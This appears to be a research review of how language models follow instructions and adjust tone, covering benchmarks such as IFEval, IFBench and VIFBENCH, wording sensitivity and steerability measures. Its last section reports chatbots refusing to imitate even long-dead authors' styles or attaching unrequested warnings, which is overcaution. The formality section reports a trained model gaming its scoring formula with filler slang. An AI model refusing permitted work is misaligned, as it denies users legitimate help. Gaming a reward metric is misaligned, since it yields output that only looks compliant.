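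To test it, the team built VIFBENCH, a set of 820 writing instructions with one answer each. Of these answers, 391 comply with the instruction and 429 don't. The constraints include eight hard types and two soft ones, tone and topic. These are the results with GPT-4.1 doing all the language-model work:

| Method | Correct verdicts | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One overall judgement | 57.4% | 69.1% |
| Constraints split up, but all judged by the model | 84.1% | 84.0% |
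| Constraints split up, with programs where possible | 95.0% | 94.8% |

The plain judge approved almost everything, including 347 of the 429 answers that broke a rule. GPT-4.1 tended to estimate word counts instead of counting. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-Max showed similar gains from the full system, but GPT-4o-mini's F1 was much lower with it (37.3%) than as a plain judge (66.6%). GPT-4o-mini often treated topics as checkable by code and wrote programs that only searched for a word such as "education".

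These figures are weak evidence of how well a system judges tone. Su and colleagues produced the failing answers by removing one code-checkable rule from the instruction before a model wrote the answer. The answer would then usually break that rule, but the procedure wasn't designed to make the tone wrong. A system could therefore do well on VIFBENCH while judging tone only crudely. The full system wrongly rejected 18 good answers, 12 of them because of the model's judgements about tone or topic. Adding programs improves the checking of mixed requests, but a model still has to judge the parts that code can't check, such as tone.

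### Checking that the meaning survived

A popular automatic test of whether a tone edit has kept the content uses embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. For two lists a and b, the usual measure is their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A value of 1 means the lists point in exactly the same direction. Developers choose a threshold and treat any rewrite that scores above it as faithful.

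Embedding similarity can miss a reversal in meaning, because a single word can reverse a sentence while leaving most of its list of numbers unchanged. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, compared "Global warming is real" with several other sentences using MPNet, a popular embedding model. The similarity to "Global warming is a hoax" was 0.81, higher than the 0.78 for "There is no doubt that global warming is real". *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with a long sentence about research grants. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96, and negating one of the two sentences raised it to 0.98.

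Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a deployed system meant to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed. It flagged any rewrite that scored below 0.60 for similarity to the original. All 56 of the meaning-breaking edits Frias made scored at least 0.83, so the system caught none of them. One edit changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. Changes from "must" to "should" were among the hardest to detect. In one of the two test sets, every such change scored as more similar to the original than any of the faithful rewrites did.

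That kind of error matters a lot for tone edits, because a model might soften "must" to "should" to make an instruction friendlier. A good rewrite, on the other hand, may replace most of the words and keep every fact. In Frias's examples, reversed instructions shared about 72% of their vocabulary with the original, while full restatements shared about 6%. Similarity scores mostly followed the wording, so a successful tone edit can get a low score and one that drops a "not" can get a high score.

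Embeddings carry some information about meaning. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with equal amounts of shared wording, the two best embedding models ranked the paraphrase as closer 79% to 90% of the time. Truong and colleagues retrained MPNet on examples of negation and hedging, which lowered the similarity to the "hoax" sentence from 0.81 to 0.39. But no single threshold worked well in Frias's tests, and fixes that looked promising on one set of examples did about as well as chance on another. The test sets were small, and all came from one project. For an email, it is safer to list the facts in the original and check each one in the rewrite.

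### How far people agree about tone

All of these comparisons treat human readers as the standard, yet readers disagree. A simple percentage of agreement can hide this, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two readers each call 95% of emails polite, and they give the same verdict on 95% of them. They would agree on 90.5% by chance alone, since 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47. *Steering Without Breaking* reports an extreme case in which two annotators agreed on the sentiment of 98% of texts but had a kappa near zero, because almost every text had the same label. Kappa from such a sample is a poor guide to how well the readers would agree on harder cases.

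Many published agreement figures combine tone with constraints that are easier to judge. Lee and colleagues report a kappa of 0.88 among three annotators across all their constraint types. For *IF-RewardBench*, pairs of college students first labelled the answers independently, with a kappa of 0.67. Kappa reached 0.87 in a later round of checking, after annotators had discussed their disagreements. The team then removed ambiguous comparisons, including those where both answers broke a constraint but one broke it less badly. This makes the data cleaner, but it excludes cases such as two emails that are both too curt, one less so than the other.

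These figures are far above the 0.31 that Lu and colleagues found for style alone. Their study used a different statistic and a different group of readers, so we can't attribute the whole gap to tone. Still, the gap suggests that tone is much harder to agree on than the pooled figures imply.

Disagreement between people limits how well a model judge can score. When new annotators ranked the answers in *IF-RewardBench*, they scored 0.755 against the final labels, compared with 0.609 for Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the 22 judges. Judges can clearly improve, but a judge that scored 1 would be matching one group's final opinions more closely than other careful readers could.

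## Do models follow kinds of rules they were not trained on?

Generalisation is easiest to test with hard constraints, and most of this work starts from IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with up to three constraints each. IFEval has 25 types of constraint. Each is a template with a blank to fill in, such as "Answer using at most N words", and a short Python function checks whether the response meets it.

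Scores on IFEval rose quickly. Dong and colleagues tested 46 models and found that a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 met every constraint on 61.6% of the prompts, while GPT-5 did so on 95.9%. Pyatkin and colleagues reported that by mid-2025 some models with only two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored above 80%.

Those scores could mean that models had become good at following rules in general, or only at following these 25 kinds. Developers had a reason to train models on these kinds, since most published an IFEval score with each new model. The technical report for one large model, Nemotron-4 340B, describes making training data by adding IFEval's types of constraint to synthetic requests.

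### IFBench

In July 2025, Pyatkin and colleagues released their 58 new constraints as a benchmark called IFBench. Some came from people who had tried them on chatbots, and the team wrote others to cover particular skills. The seven categories are counting, ratios, words, sentences, format, copying and "custom". One constraint requires every Nth word to be in French, and another requires at least N different people's names.

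The team added one or two of these constraints to each of 300 real, previously unpublished chat requests, and human annotators checked that each request and its constraints made sense together. Some tests ask for a new answer and others for a rewrite. The strict score is based on the answer exactly as written. The loose score leaves out things like an opening line or bold type, so "Sure, here's your summary" doesn't fail an otherwise correct answer.

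GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B scored below 50% on IFBench. Tülu 3 8B, a small open model, scored 82.4% on IFEval but 28.9% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues concluded that most models "strongly overfit" to IFEval's constraints, meaning they had learned those particular rules rather than the general skill of following constraints.

### How much of the gap has closed?

Some companies' models have closed much of the gap between 50% and a perfect score on IFBench. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, listed Grok 4.3 at the top of its *IFBench Benchmark* page in late November 2026, with 83.3%. In May, Ai2 (2026), the institute where much of the IFBench team works, published the same company's results for other models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 75.9%, but Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored between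 54.3% and 58.6%.

These models are all older than GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, the leading models of December 2026. The comparison with 2025 is also approximate, because Artificial Analysis uses 294 questions and runs each one five times.

Ai2 wrote in May that IFBench, unlike most benchmarks, had not saturated. A month later, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the benchmark from its overall index because it no longer separated the leading models well enough. The top score was 82.9% in May and has barely moved since. Models may have stopped improving at following unfamiliar kinds of rules, or some of the remaining questions may be flawed or close to impossible.

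It's hard to tell how much of the rise is generalisation. Anyone can download IFBench's constraints and checking programs, so developers could have trained on them, as they did with IFEval's. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave private tests more weight in its index in September because of the same worry about gaming. But Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that most laboratories concentrate on coding and tool use, and that following complicated instructions rarely improves as a by-product. Scores cluster by company and do not track general ability, which fits Jackson's account. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 was near the top of the overall index but far down the list for IFBench.

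### Training on some rules and testing on others

Pyatkin and colleagues trained small open models so that they could control which rules were familiar. The training used the 25 constraints from IFEval and 29 more that they wrote, which are separate from the 58 in IFBench. IFEval therefore measures how well these models follow familiar rules, and IFBench measures how well they follow new ones.

The training uses verifiable rewards. The team first takes a request from a public collection and adds between one and six constraints, using a list of conflicts to avoid contradictory pairs. The model writes 16 answers to it. Programs check every constraint in each answer, and the reward is a weighted sum, as with checklists:

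reward = v₁m₁w₁ + v₂m₂w₂ + … + vₙmₙwₙ

Here v is the program's result for one constraint, and the multiplier m and weight w set how much that constraint counts. If each pass counts as 1 and each failure as 0, the reward is the number of constraints met. The model then learns from these rewards the same way as in *LSRIF*. A typical run took about a day.

The main results were as follows:

| Model | IFEval (familiar rules) | IFBench (new rules) |
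|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, as released | 82.4 | 28.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B, earlier version used as the starting point | 81.1 | 25.5 |
| The same version after this training | 92.2 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7 | 31.3 |
| The same model after this training | 89.1 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base model after this training | 87.8 | 53.7 |

Practice on one set of rules clearly helped with another. Tülu's score on IFBench's word rules rose from 7.0% to 48.1%, and its score on format rules rose from 35.2% to 64.3%. But the team designed the 29 training constraints to teach counting, copying and formatting, basic skills that IFBench also tests. The result is therefore good evidence that a model can apply a practised skill to an unfamiliar rule, but weaker evidence that it can follow a rule that requires a skill it hasn't practised. The training also made the models' answers worse in general.

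The base model did best on IFBench, even though it started with no instruction tuning. The team had it write out its reasoning before answering, which probably helps with counting rules. It scored 67.7% on those rules, while the trained Tülu scored 53.1%.

Several smaller experiments varied one part of the training at a time. Training on requests with up to five or six constraints worked better than stopping at three, even though no test prompt had more than three. The team also trained models on the 29 new constraints plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or all 25 of IFEval's. The full set gave the best IFEval score, but the number of IFEval constraints had less effect on the IFBench score, so training on IFEval's constraints apparently helps a model mostly with those constraints.

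Even when a rule was familiar, a model trained only on other values for it, such as higher sentence limits, consistently did worse than a model trained on the tested range. A model trained on a wider range that included the tested one did at least as well as the model trained on the exact range, and often better. This suggests that part of what these models learned about a rule was tied to the values used in training.

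Leaving a whole category of IFEval's constraints out of training lowered the IFEval score most when the category was length or keywords. Leaving out rules about capital letters or format barely changed the score, which stayed as high as 89.65%. This may not show generalisation to unseen categories, because Tülu already followed capital-letter and format rules more often than keyword and length rules before any of this training. It met 94.2% of the format rules and 82.9% of the capital-letter rules, compared with 79.3% of the keyword rules and 68.6% of the length rules.

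The rewriting tests are the closest to everyday editing. After training only on requests that included their constraints, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 45.9% on IFBench when writing a new answer and 71.7% when rewriting an existing one. A copy trained only on rewriting scored 34.7% on new answers and 68.6% on rewrites. Training on new answers therefore carried over to rewriting much better than the reverse. Some of the high rewriting scores may come from rewrites that lost content, though, because the scoring programs don't check for that.

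### The same rule in different words

A model may follow a rule in one prompt and break it when the prompt is worded differently. To test this, Dong and colleagues built IFEval++, which groups each IFEval prompt with nine variants called cousin prompts. Three reword the original, three add a harmless extra request, and three change the constraint's value or the task. A model passes a group only if it succeeds on all ten prompts.

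Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, had the largest drop. It passed 58.0% of the original prompts but only 22.2% of the groups. The study's abstract reports this as a 61.8% drop, which is relative to the original score. GPT-5, the most reliable of the 46 models, fell from 95.9% to 78.4%.

Some decline is inevitable when a model has to succeed ten times instead of once. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance on every prompt and its failures were independent, it would pass all ten about 66% of the time (0.959¹⁰ = 0.66). It did better because its failures were concentrated in certain groups of prompts. The drop therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 was much worse at the variants than at the originals, though a user who tries several similar requests will still meet a failure more often than the headline score suggests.

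Rewording caused the fewest failures. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rewordings in 90.4% of groups, compared with 88.7% for changes to the value or task and 86.5% for extra requests. The programs did not check whether the model had obeyed the extra requests, so merely adding them made it break the original rule more often. In a trial with Qwen3-8B, even changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could turn many passes into failures.

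Dong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on new variants of IFEval's prompts, and its score on the groups rose steadily. The same amount of training on a general collection of instructions lowered the score slightly. This is again what one would expect if models learn something close to their training examples, although the training prompts closely resembled the test prompts.

A much larger wording effect appears in an audit from October 2026. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked models 100 short factual questions and required answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. They kept the question, the required length, the model and the checking program the same, and changed only how the instruction was phrased. These are average results for eleven models, with eight words as the example:

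| Wording | Answers with the exact length |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly eight words | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly eight words | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly eight words | 46.9% |
| Do not use more or fewer than eight words | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than eight | 28.9% |

When told to use five words, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly answered one question with "Jupiter is the largest planet." When told to avoid any other number of words, it added "here" at the end, making six words. Its average fell from 54.7% with the first wording to 4.7% with the second. In a further set of wordings, "Use no word count except N" did worst, at 18.7%.

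Negative phrasing can't be the whole explanation. "Do not fail to answer" is negative but didn't reduce compliance. When Zhan and colleagues kept the instruction positive and moved the number to the end of the sentence, average compliance across nine of the models fell from 54.9% to 36.7%, nearly as low as the 33.8% for the "avoid" version. For another rule, which required answering only in JSON, the "avoid" wording worked best, although models still complied only 20.6% of the time.

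The effect was much smaller when the rule was easier. When the answer could have 8 to 12 words, six models complied 89.4% of the time with the positive wording and 80.6% with the "avoid" wording. The effect was large for a rule that a given keyword must appear exactly once, with compliance falling from 77.4% to 44.3%. Most answers that failed under the "avoid" wording left the keyword out, perhaps because the models took the instruction as a ban on the word.

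The people who checked the wordings had little trouble understanding them. All five agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" requires exactly N words, yet models complied with it 12.2 percentage points less often than with the plain version. But hardly anyone would type some of these wordings, which may be why the effect is so much larger than for Dong and colleagues' more natural rewordings. The audit also ran GPT-5.5 with reasoning turned off, and a model that can draft an answer and count the words before replying may be less sensitive to phrasing.

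Wording can even change which model ranks first. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first with the plain instruction but fifth with "Use no word count except N", where Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked first. Nearly a quarter of model pairs swapped order between those two wordings. A benchmark that uses a single template for each rule therefore measures both a model's skill with the rule and its familiarity with that template.

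### Overfitting or harder rules?

The main evidence for overfitting is that models score lower on IFBench than on IFEval. But IFBench's rules look harder as well as being new. Writing in lowercase is easier than putting every fifth word in French or keeping a ratio of two statements to each question. A model with no special practice on either benchmark would probably still do worse on IFBench, so overfitting probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

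The wording audit supports this reply. Word limits are among the most familiar rules, yet models still missed an exact one about half the time. Counting seems to be difficult for these models in itself, at least when they answer without reasoning first. Tülu's score on IFBench's counting rules rose from 45.3% to 53.1%, a smaller gain than on the benchmark's other rules, despite training meant to teach counting.

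Yet difficulty can't be the whole explanation either. In one experiment, Pyatkin and colleagues compared two training methods on the same 31,751 prompts. The more successful method, which used the verifiable rewards described above, raised Tülu's IFEval score from 81.1% to 89.65%, removing 45% of its failures. It raised Tülu's IFBench score only from 25.5% to 30.6%, removing 7%. Hard rules might be slower to learn, but the results for disjoint number ranges also suggest that difficulty isn't the whole explanation, because the rules and the test were identical and only the practised values differed. Ai2's figures add to the doubt, because the most capable models do not lead IFBench, as they should if it were simply harder.

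So both explanations are probably partly right, but the published scores do not show how much each contributes. A fair test would compare familiar and unfamiliar rules of equal difficulty, using the same requests, number of rules per request, phrasing, checker strictness and amount of reasoning.

The hardest part of comparing familiar rules with new ones is matching their difficulty. *LexInstructEval* (2025), a benchmark of 2,475 instructions in English and Chinese, offers one approach. It describes each rule by where in the text to look, what comparison to make and what value to compare with. For example, "Exactly 5 sentences" means counting the sentences and checking that the count equals 5. A formula grades each instruction as easy, medium or hard based on the complexity of those parts and the number of rules. Researchers could compare familiar and new rules within a grade, although a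 grade based on a rule's structure may not match how hard the rule is for models to follow.

Another approach would avoid grading altogether. Researchers could divide a set of rules in half, train one copy of a model on each half, and test both copies on all of them. Every rule would then be familiar to one copy and new to the other, so its difficulty would cancel out:

cost of novelty = average over all rules of (pass rate when trained on the rule − pass rate when not)

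If models followed kinds of rules they were not trained on almost as well as kinds they were trained on, that would mean they had learned to follow rules in general. The experiments that left out a category come close to testing this, but they removed one category at a time and started from a model that was already good at some of the categories.

### From countable rules to tone

All of these results concern hard constraints. IFBench includes only constraints that a program can check, so it has no rule about casual tone, although Ai2's article about it begins with users who might ask for "a rewrite in a casual tone". Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that this restriction leaves out many constraints people really use, and that some of the constraints in IFBench may seem contrived.

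A model that scores poorly on IFBench could still be good at adapting its tone, because many of IFBench's rules require counting or planning ahead word by word, and making an email less curt requires neither. A high score doesn't guarantee skill with tone either. The training that raises IFBench scores depends on a program that checks responses and is almost never wrong, and model judges of tone are much less reliable.

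Sensitivity to wording seems more likely to carry over to rules about tone. "Sound friendlier", "don't be so cold" and "avoid any tone other than a warm one" mean much the same thing, but a model that responds differently to three versions of a word limit may well respond differently to these too. The differences would be harder to notice than differences in length, because no program could count them.

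Researchers could adapt the held-out test to tone using an open model such as Tülu, whose instruction-tuning data is public. They could delete every request for sarcasm from that data, train one copy of the model on the reduced data and another on the full data, and ask people to judge which copy is better at sarcasm on request. Both copies would still have learned to predict text that included plenty of sarcasm, so the test would show whether a model can connect a new instruction to a style it already knows, which is what most requests about tone require.

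## Can models change a tone by the amount asked, and nothing else?

For common tones, models rarely get the direction of a request wrong. In November 2025, Purpura and colleagues tested seven models on marketing emails, product reviews, FAQ entries and staff memos. Every model followed the instruction to use positive language more than 99.5% of the time, though some requests contained 20 constraints. The pass mark was lenient, but someone who wants a broadly positive text will still nearly always get one.

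Readability was harder, and the more capable models did no better at it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet hit the target range 60% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 54%, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B hit it 77% of the time. The models also broke a rule against unsupported superlatives, such as "best", 21% to 34% of the time. A positive tone may encourage such words, but the models wrote positively too consistently for the results to confirm this.

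To test whether a model can follow a request like "make this email slightly less curt", an evaluator has to check that the email became only slightly less curt and that its other qualities stayed the same.

### Requests as distances

*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) measured whether models change a text by the amount asked and whether they change anything else. It scored each text on reading difficulty (the Flesch-Kincaid grade), formality (Heylighen and Dewaele's part-of-speech formula), variety of vocabulary, and length. Each scale runs from 0 to 1 and covers the middle 95% of about 8,300 news articles, Reddit posts, passages from novels and television recaps. On the difficulty scale, 0 is a school grade of 2.8 and 1 is a grade of 12.9.

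A request to rewrite a text is then an arrow from the source to a target. The error is the distance between the target and the point where the rewrite landed, and it has two parts. Miscalibration means changing the requested quality by too much or too little. A side effect is a movement at right angles to the arrow:

miscalibration = error along the requested direction / distance requested

side effect = distance moved at right angles / total distance moved

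Suppose a text scores 0.3 for difficulty and 0.4 for formality, and the user wants it harder to read but no more formal. The target is (0.7, 0.4), and the model's rewrite lands at (0.6, 0.6). In the original units, the user wanted to go from a grade of about 5.8 to 9.9 and got 8.9, while the formality score rose from about 52 to 58. The three measures are:

error = √(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.22

miscalibration = 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25

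side effect = 0.2 / √(0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.55

The rewrite made three quarters of the requested change, but the text also became much more formal. If the model had returned the text unchanged, miscalibration would have been 1 and the side effect 0.

### "Slightly" and "much"

Users do not give coordinates in their requests, so Chang and colleagues expressed distances in words. Every requested change was between 0.1 and 0.7. Their prompts used "slightly" for changes below 0.2, "much" for changes above 0.5, and no modifier for those in between. "Slightly harder to read" therefore meant a rise of one to two school grades, and "much harder" meant five to seven.

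The models had no access to this scale, and a careful human editor might also have guessed wrong. To allow for this, Chang and colleagues sorted targets and results into the same three bands before scoring them. The shortfall in the example above would not count, because "harder to read" without a qualifier covers changes of both 0.3 and 0.4. They still expected some miscalibration, since the change a model makes for "slightly" may differ from the one they meant.

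The main test had 2,048 requests, 32 for each of 64 texts. Each request was to change three of the four qualities and leave everything else alone. Llama-3.3-70B had a median error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing points at random, and GPT-4.1 did slightly better at 0.429. The newest models tested date from April 2025.

Larger models were better at judging how much to change the tone, but their side effects were barely smaller. Median miscalibration was 0.667 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Llama-3.3-70B had the lowest median side-effect score of any model, at 0.718. At that level, a rewrite moves the text slightly further in unrequested directions than in the requested one.

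That figure overstates how much models change things nobody asked them to change, because it also counts uneven responses to the request itself. Suppose a user asks for a text to become harder and more formal by equal amounts, and the model makes it exactly as hard as requested but leaves the formality alone. The side effect is 0.71, even though the model made no unrequested change. With three requested changes per prompt, some of the measured side effects must come from models fulfilling one part of a request better than another.

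Requests that mentioned difficulty but not formality give cleaner evidence. Given these requests, Llama-3.3-70B tended to make texts more formal as well as harder to read. Its median error was also higher when a request asked for the two qualities to change in opposite directions, such as "harder to read but less formal", than when it asked for them to change in the same direction (0.535 compared with 0.404). GPT-4.1, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and Qwen3-32B showed the same pattern.

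Chang and colleagues deliberately gave rare combinations, such as making a text both harder to read and less formal, as much weight as common ones. Milder versions of the problem are common, though. A lawyer may want a letter to sound less stiff without simplifying the advice, and the sender of the curt email may want it to be warmer without making it longer.

### Three attempts at a remedy

Better prompts brought the size of the change closer to what was asked. When Chang and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B specific suggestions, such as using fewer contractions, and stopped telling it to change nothing else, median miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.444. The instruction to change nothing else may have made the model too cautious. Side effects stayed high with every prompt they tried.

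They also had the model write several versions and kept the one with the smallest error, which is called best-of-N sampling. With four versions, Llama-3.1-8B's median error was 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's with one version. The model could evidently write better versions than it usually did. Each doubling of the number of versions, up to 128, lowered the median error by at most 0.031. The method also needs a way to pick the best version. A program can do that for school grades, but for "slightly less curt" the user would have to read all the versions.

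The third remedy was reinforcement learning, with a penalty equal to the square of the error. To keep the problem simple, Chang and colleagues used only the difficulty and formality scales and asked for one change at a time. These are the average results for Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 requests about texts that it had not seen in training:

| Version | Error | Miscalibration | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
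| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Best of 128 versions, before training | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained only to reduce miscalibration | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained only to reduce side effects | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained to reduce the whole error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training on the whole error cut it by more than half. The gain came from better calibration, while side effects rose slightly. The untrained model's side-effect score was low partly because it returned the source text unchanged for 13.2% of requests. Its average miscalibration was also close to 1, the score for doing nothing. After training, the model stopped copying the source text and made much larger edits.

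The trained model also seemed to handle pairs of changes that it had never practised. Before training, requests that pulled the two qualities in opposite directions produced larger side effects than requests that moved them together (0.330 against 0.216). After training, the figures were nearly equal (0.317 and 0.322), almost entirely because side effects grew for requests that moved the qualities together. Chang and colleagues nonetheless read the result as a sign that the model had learned to control the qualities separately.

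### What the formality score rewards

Chang and colleagues scored texts with formulas so that a judge's mistakes would not be mistaken for a model's. But counting parts of speech does not capture what most readers mean by "formal", so the insulting version of the email about the figures scored as the most formal of the three.

A model trained on such a score can learn to change it by overusing the kinds of words the formula counts. One such model, asked to make a news story less formal, changed "thrust into the limelight" to "totally getting roasted" and described people as "all like super angry at this guy". Adverbs rose from 4.3% of the words to 14.2%, and interjections from almost none to 7.4%. The score fell by 17.3 points on a scale that covers less than 30, and readers would agree that the new version is less formal, but few editors would have wanted it.

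The same rewrite shows a problem with the difficulty score. The filler words raised the average sentence length from 23 words to 33, which raised the grade from 9.9 to 12.6. That increase counted as a side effect, though a person might not find the slangy version harder to read.

Other side effects would bother readers too. Asked to make a Reddit post more formal but easier to read, the untrained model turned "i know x from high school" into a sentence about "the individual in question". Its longer words alone raised the reading level by about seven school grades. The trained model also used longer words, but made up for them by cutting the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5.

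As a check, Chang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B compare originals with rewrites. Its judgments of which text was more formal matched the formula 73% of the time. The model was an unreliable judge, since its judgments of which text was longer matched the word count only 84% of the time. The results are good evidence that models change several qualities together when the user wants to change only one. They are weaker evidence about the size of the problem for formality as readers understand it, and they don't cover warmth or curtness.

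### Two qualities at once

A model judge can score qualities for which no formula exists. Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, used GPT-4.1 to study three pairs of qualities: humour and persuasiveness, clarity and politeness, and formality and assertiveness. They chose pairs in which a reader can tell the two qualities apart and might want to adjust them separately. *From Instruction to Output* (2026), a survey of prompting methods, concludes that prompting works well for one stylistic quality, but that asking for several often improves one at the expense of another.

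Labroo and colleagues asked three models to write arguments, stories and descriptions of structured data, with 75 examples of each. The prompt set the level of a quality from 0 (absent) to 4 (as strong as possible), so each example produced five texts. GPT-4.1 compared the texts two at a time, in both orders, and the comparisons gave a ranking. The score is the rank correlation between this ranking and the requested levels:

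ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1))

With five texts, n is 5. A perfect order scores 1, and random orders average 0. If the judge swaps two neighbouring texts, the sum of squared differences is 2 and the score is 0.9.

The models first adjusted one quality alone. They then did so with a second quality also in the prompt, held at the same level for all five texts. These are the average scores for stories, with the single-quality score first:

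| Quality adjusted | Second quality | Llama-11B | Gemma-12B | Qwen-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | Persuasiveness | 0.81 → 0.36 | 0.95 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.90 |
| Persuasiveness | Humour | 0.80 → 0.59 | 0.97 → 0.69 | 0.93 → 0.85 |
| Clarity | Politeness | 0.45 → −0.01 | 0.92 → 0.35 | 0.89 → 0.74 |
| Politeness | Clarity | 0.84 → 0.71 | 0.98 → 0.86 | 0.96 → 0.95 |

In tests by Labroo and colleagues, Llama-11B lost most of its control over humour when the prompt also mentioned persuasiveness. Qwen-14B kept almost all of its control over humour, and in arguments it scored at least 0.94 on both formality and assertiveness even when the prompt set both. The three models tested are close in size, so size alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Llama-11B belongs to an older generation than the other two, which suggests that newer training has reduced the interference. The study did not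 test any of the leading commercial models.

Clarity was hard to control even when it was the only attribute requested. When writing arguments, Llama-11B scored −0.02 for clarity, so the requested level had no effect. Qwen-14B scored only 0.65. One possible reason is that chat models learn to always write clearly, so they struggle to produce the muddled text that level 0 requires. A judge may also find it hard to rank five texts that are all fairly clear.

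A high rank correlation doesn't show that the model changed the tone by the right amount. Five stories could differ only faintly in humour and still score 1 if they were in the right order. The test shows whether a model's stories get funnier as the requested level of humour rises, but a user who asks for a little humour may still get too much.

### Asking for a number

In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues at Apple (2026) asked small models to write a story with a specific level of formality between 0 and 1, and a neural network scored the result. If the score was wrong, they told the model whether the story was too formal or too informal, and gave it both the requested number and the actual one. This continued for up to five turns.

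Even with feedback that precise, the models often overshot the target, and all three leaned towards formal writing when the prompt contained no examples. Examples helped Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B more than feedback did. With five examples in the first prompt, both could reach every part of the scale by the fifth turn from at least 90% of the conversation openings in the test, but SmolLM3-3B could not.

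A model can reach every part of the scale and still miss the number requested. Qwen3-4B usually came close to the requested number, with a median error of 0.09 after five examples and five turns. Without examples, even Qwen's 14-billion-parameter model missed by about 0.25 on average, while random results would miss by 0.33.

These figures may exaggerate the difficulty, partly because few users think of formality as a decimal. A neural scorer's output can also reflect its confidence that a text is formal rather than how formal the text is. In that case, a moderately formal story would not reliably score 0.5.

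A slider works without a shared meaning of "slightly", because the user can look at the result and move the slider again. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) describes sliders for tone words such as "enthusiastic" and "playful". In one example, an invitation to a campus event begins with a plain request to attend. With enthusiasm turned up to 3, it includes a call to "show our love for a greener future".

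In the playfulness example, the content changes along with the tone. At the first setting, the text is a plain definition of a large language model. At the second, it adds that the model is like "a chatbot with a PhD", and at the third, it compares the model to a librarian who can't actually read a book. The tone moved in the right direction each time, but the text also gained questionable claims that weren't in the original definition.

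### Vague and specific instructions

Someone who gets the wrong amount of warmth can instead ask for specific signs of it, such as a greeting and a word of thanks. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models follow such specific instructions as well as they follow vague ones. Its benchmark, SteerEval, has three levels of specificity. For enthusiasm, the first-level instruction is only to show high enthusiasm, the second is to use celebratory emphasis, and the third is to include the word "hooray".

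Xu and colleagues tested Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4.1-mini rated each answer from 0 to 4 on the requested quality, on following the rest of the instruction and on fluency. They combined the three ratings with a harmonic mean, which drops sharply if any one is low.

Xu and colleagues conclude that control often degrades as the target becomes more specific, but their results show this mainly for steering vectors, which change a model's internal activations instead of its prompt. With one steering method, Gemma's average score fell from 2.76 at the vaguest level to 0.07 at the most specific. With ordinary prompts, the score stayed around 3 at all three levels.

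Being specific therefore seems to have little downside when the instruction is in the prompt. It also makes the result easier to check, since anyone can see whether an email includes a word of thanks. But the user, rather than the model, then has to know which words will make the email sound warmer to its recipient.

### Named authors

"Write it like Stephen King" asks for many qualities, including vocabulary, rhythm, subject matter and mood, without naming any of them. A model may fail at it because it can't reproduce the voice or because its developer has told it not to.

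Some failures clearly come from a lack of ability. The University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author’s voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), an interview about a study of literary imitation, describes models that researchers trained further on individual authors' books. Results varied by author. The model imitating the novelist Tony Tulathimutte wrote fluently but did not capture his style. He has published fewer books, which left less text for training, and his mix of transgressive humour, internet slang and sudden changes of tone tends to come out bland. Some ordinary readers might still rate the imitation highly, because prose can be good without capturing a particular author's voice.

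Models also fail by refusing the request. In July 2026, ChatGPT began declining to write in a named author's exact style and offered the author's broad qualities instead. For Stephen King, it suggested an original piece with "small-town dread". The Next Web (2026) reported that an audit published on 15 July found ChatGPT refusing to imitate living authors but not dead ones, and that by 27 July it was refusing both. Hajdari (2026), in *Copyright win?*, also reported that the refusals covered authors who had been dead for decades.

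Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT can no longer help rip off your favorite author*, asked ChatGPT to rewrite the opening of the *Odyssey*. It would not copy King's style directly, but it would copy that of Shakespeare or Christopher Marlowe, whose works are long out of copyright. OpenAI was facing several copyright lawsuits from authors at the time. In the July audit, Gemini imitated authors freely, Claude and Copilot did so with disclaimers or warnings, and Perplexity refused to imitate any author, living or dead.

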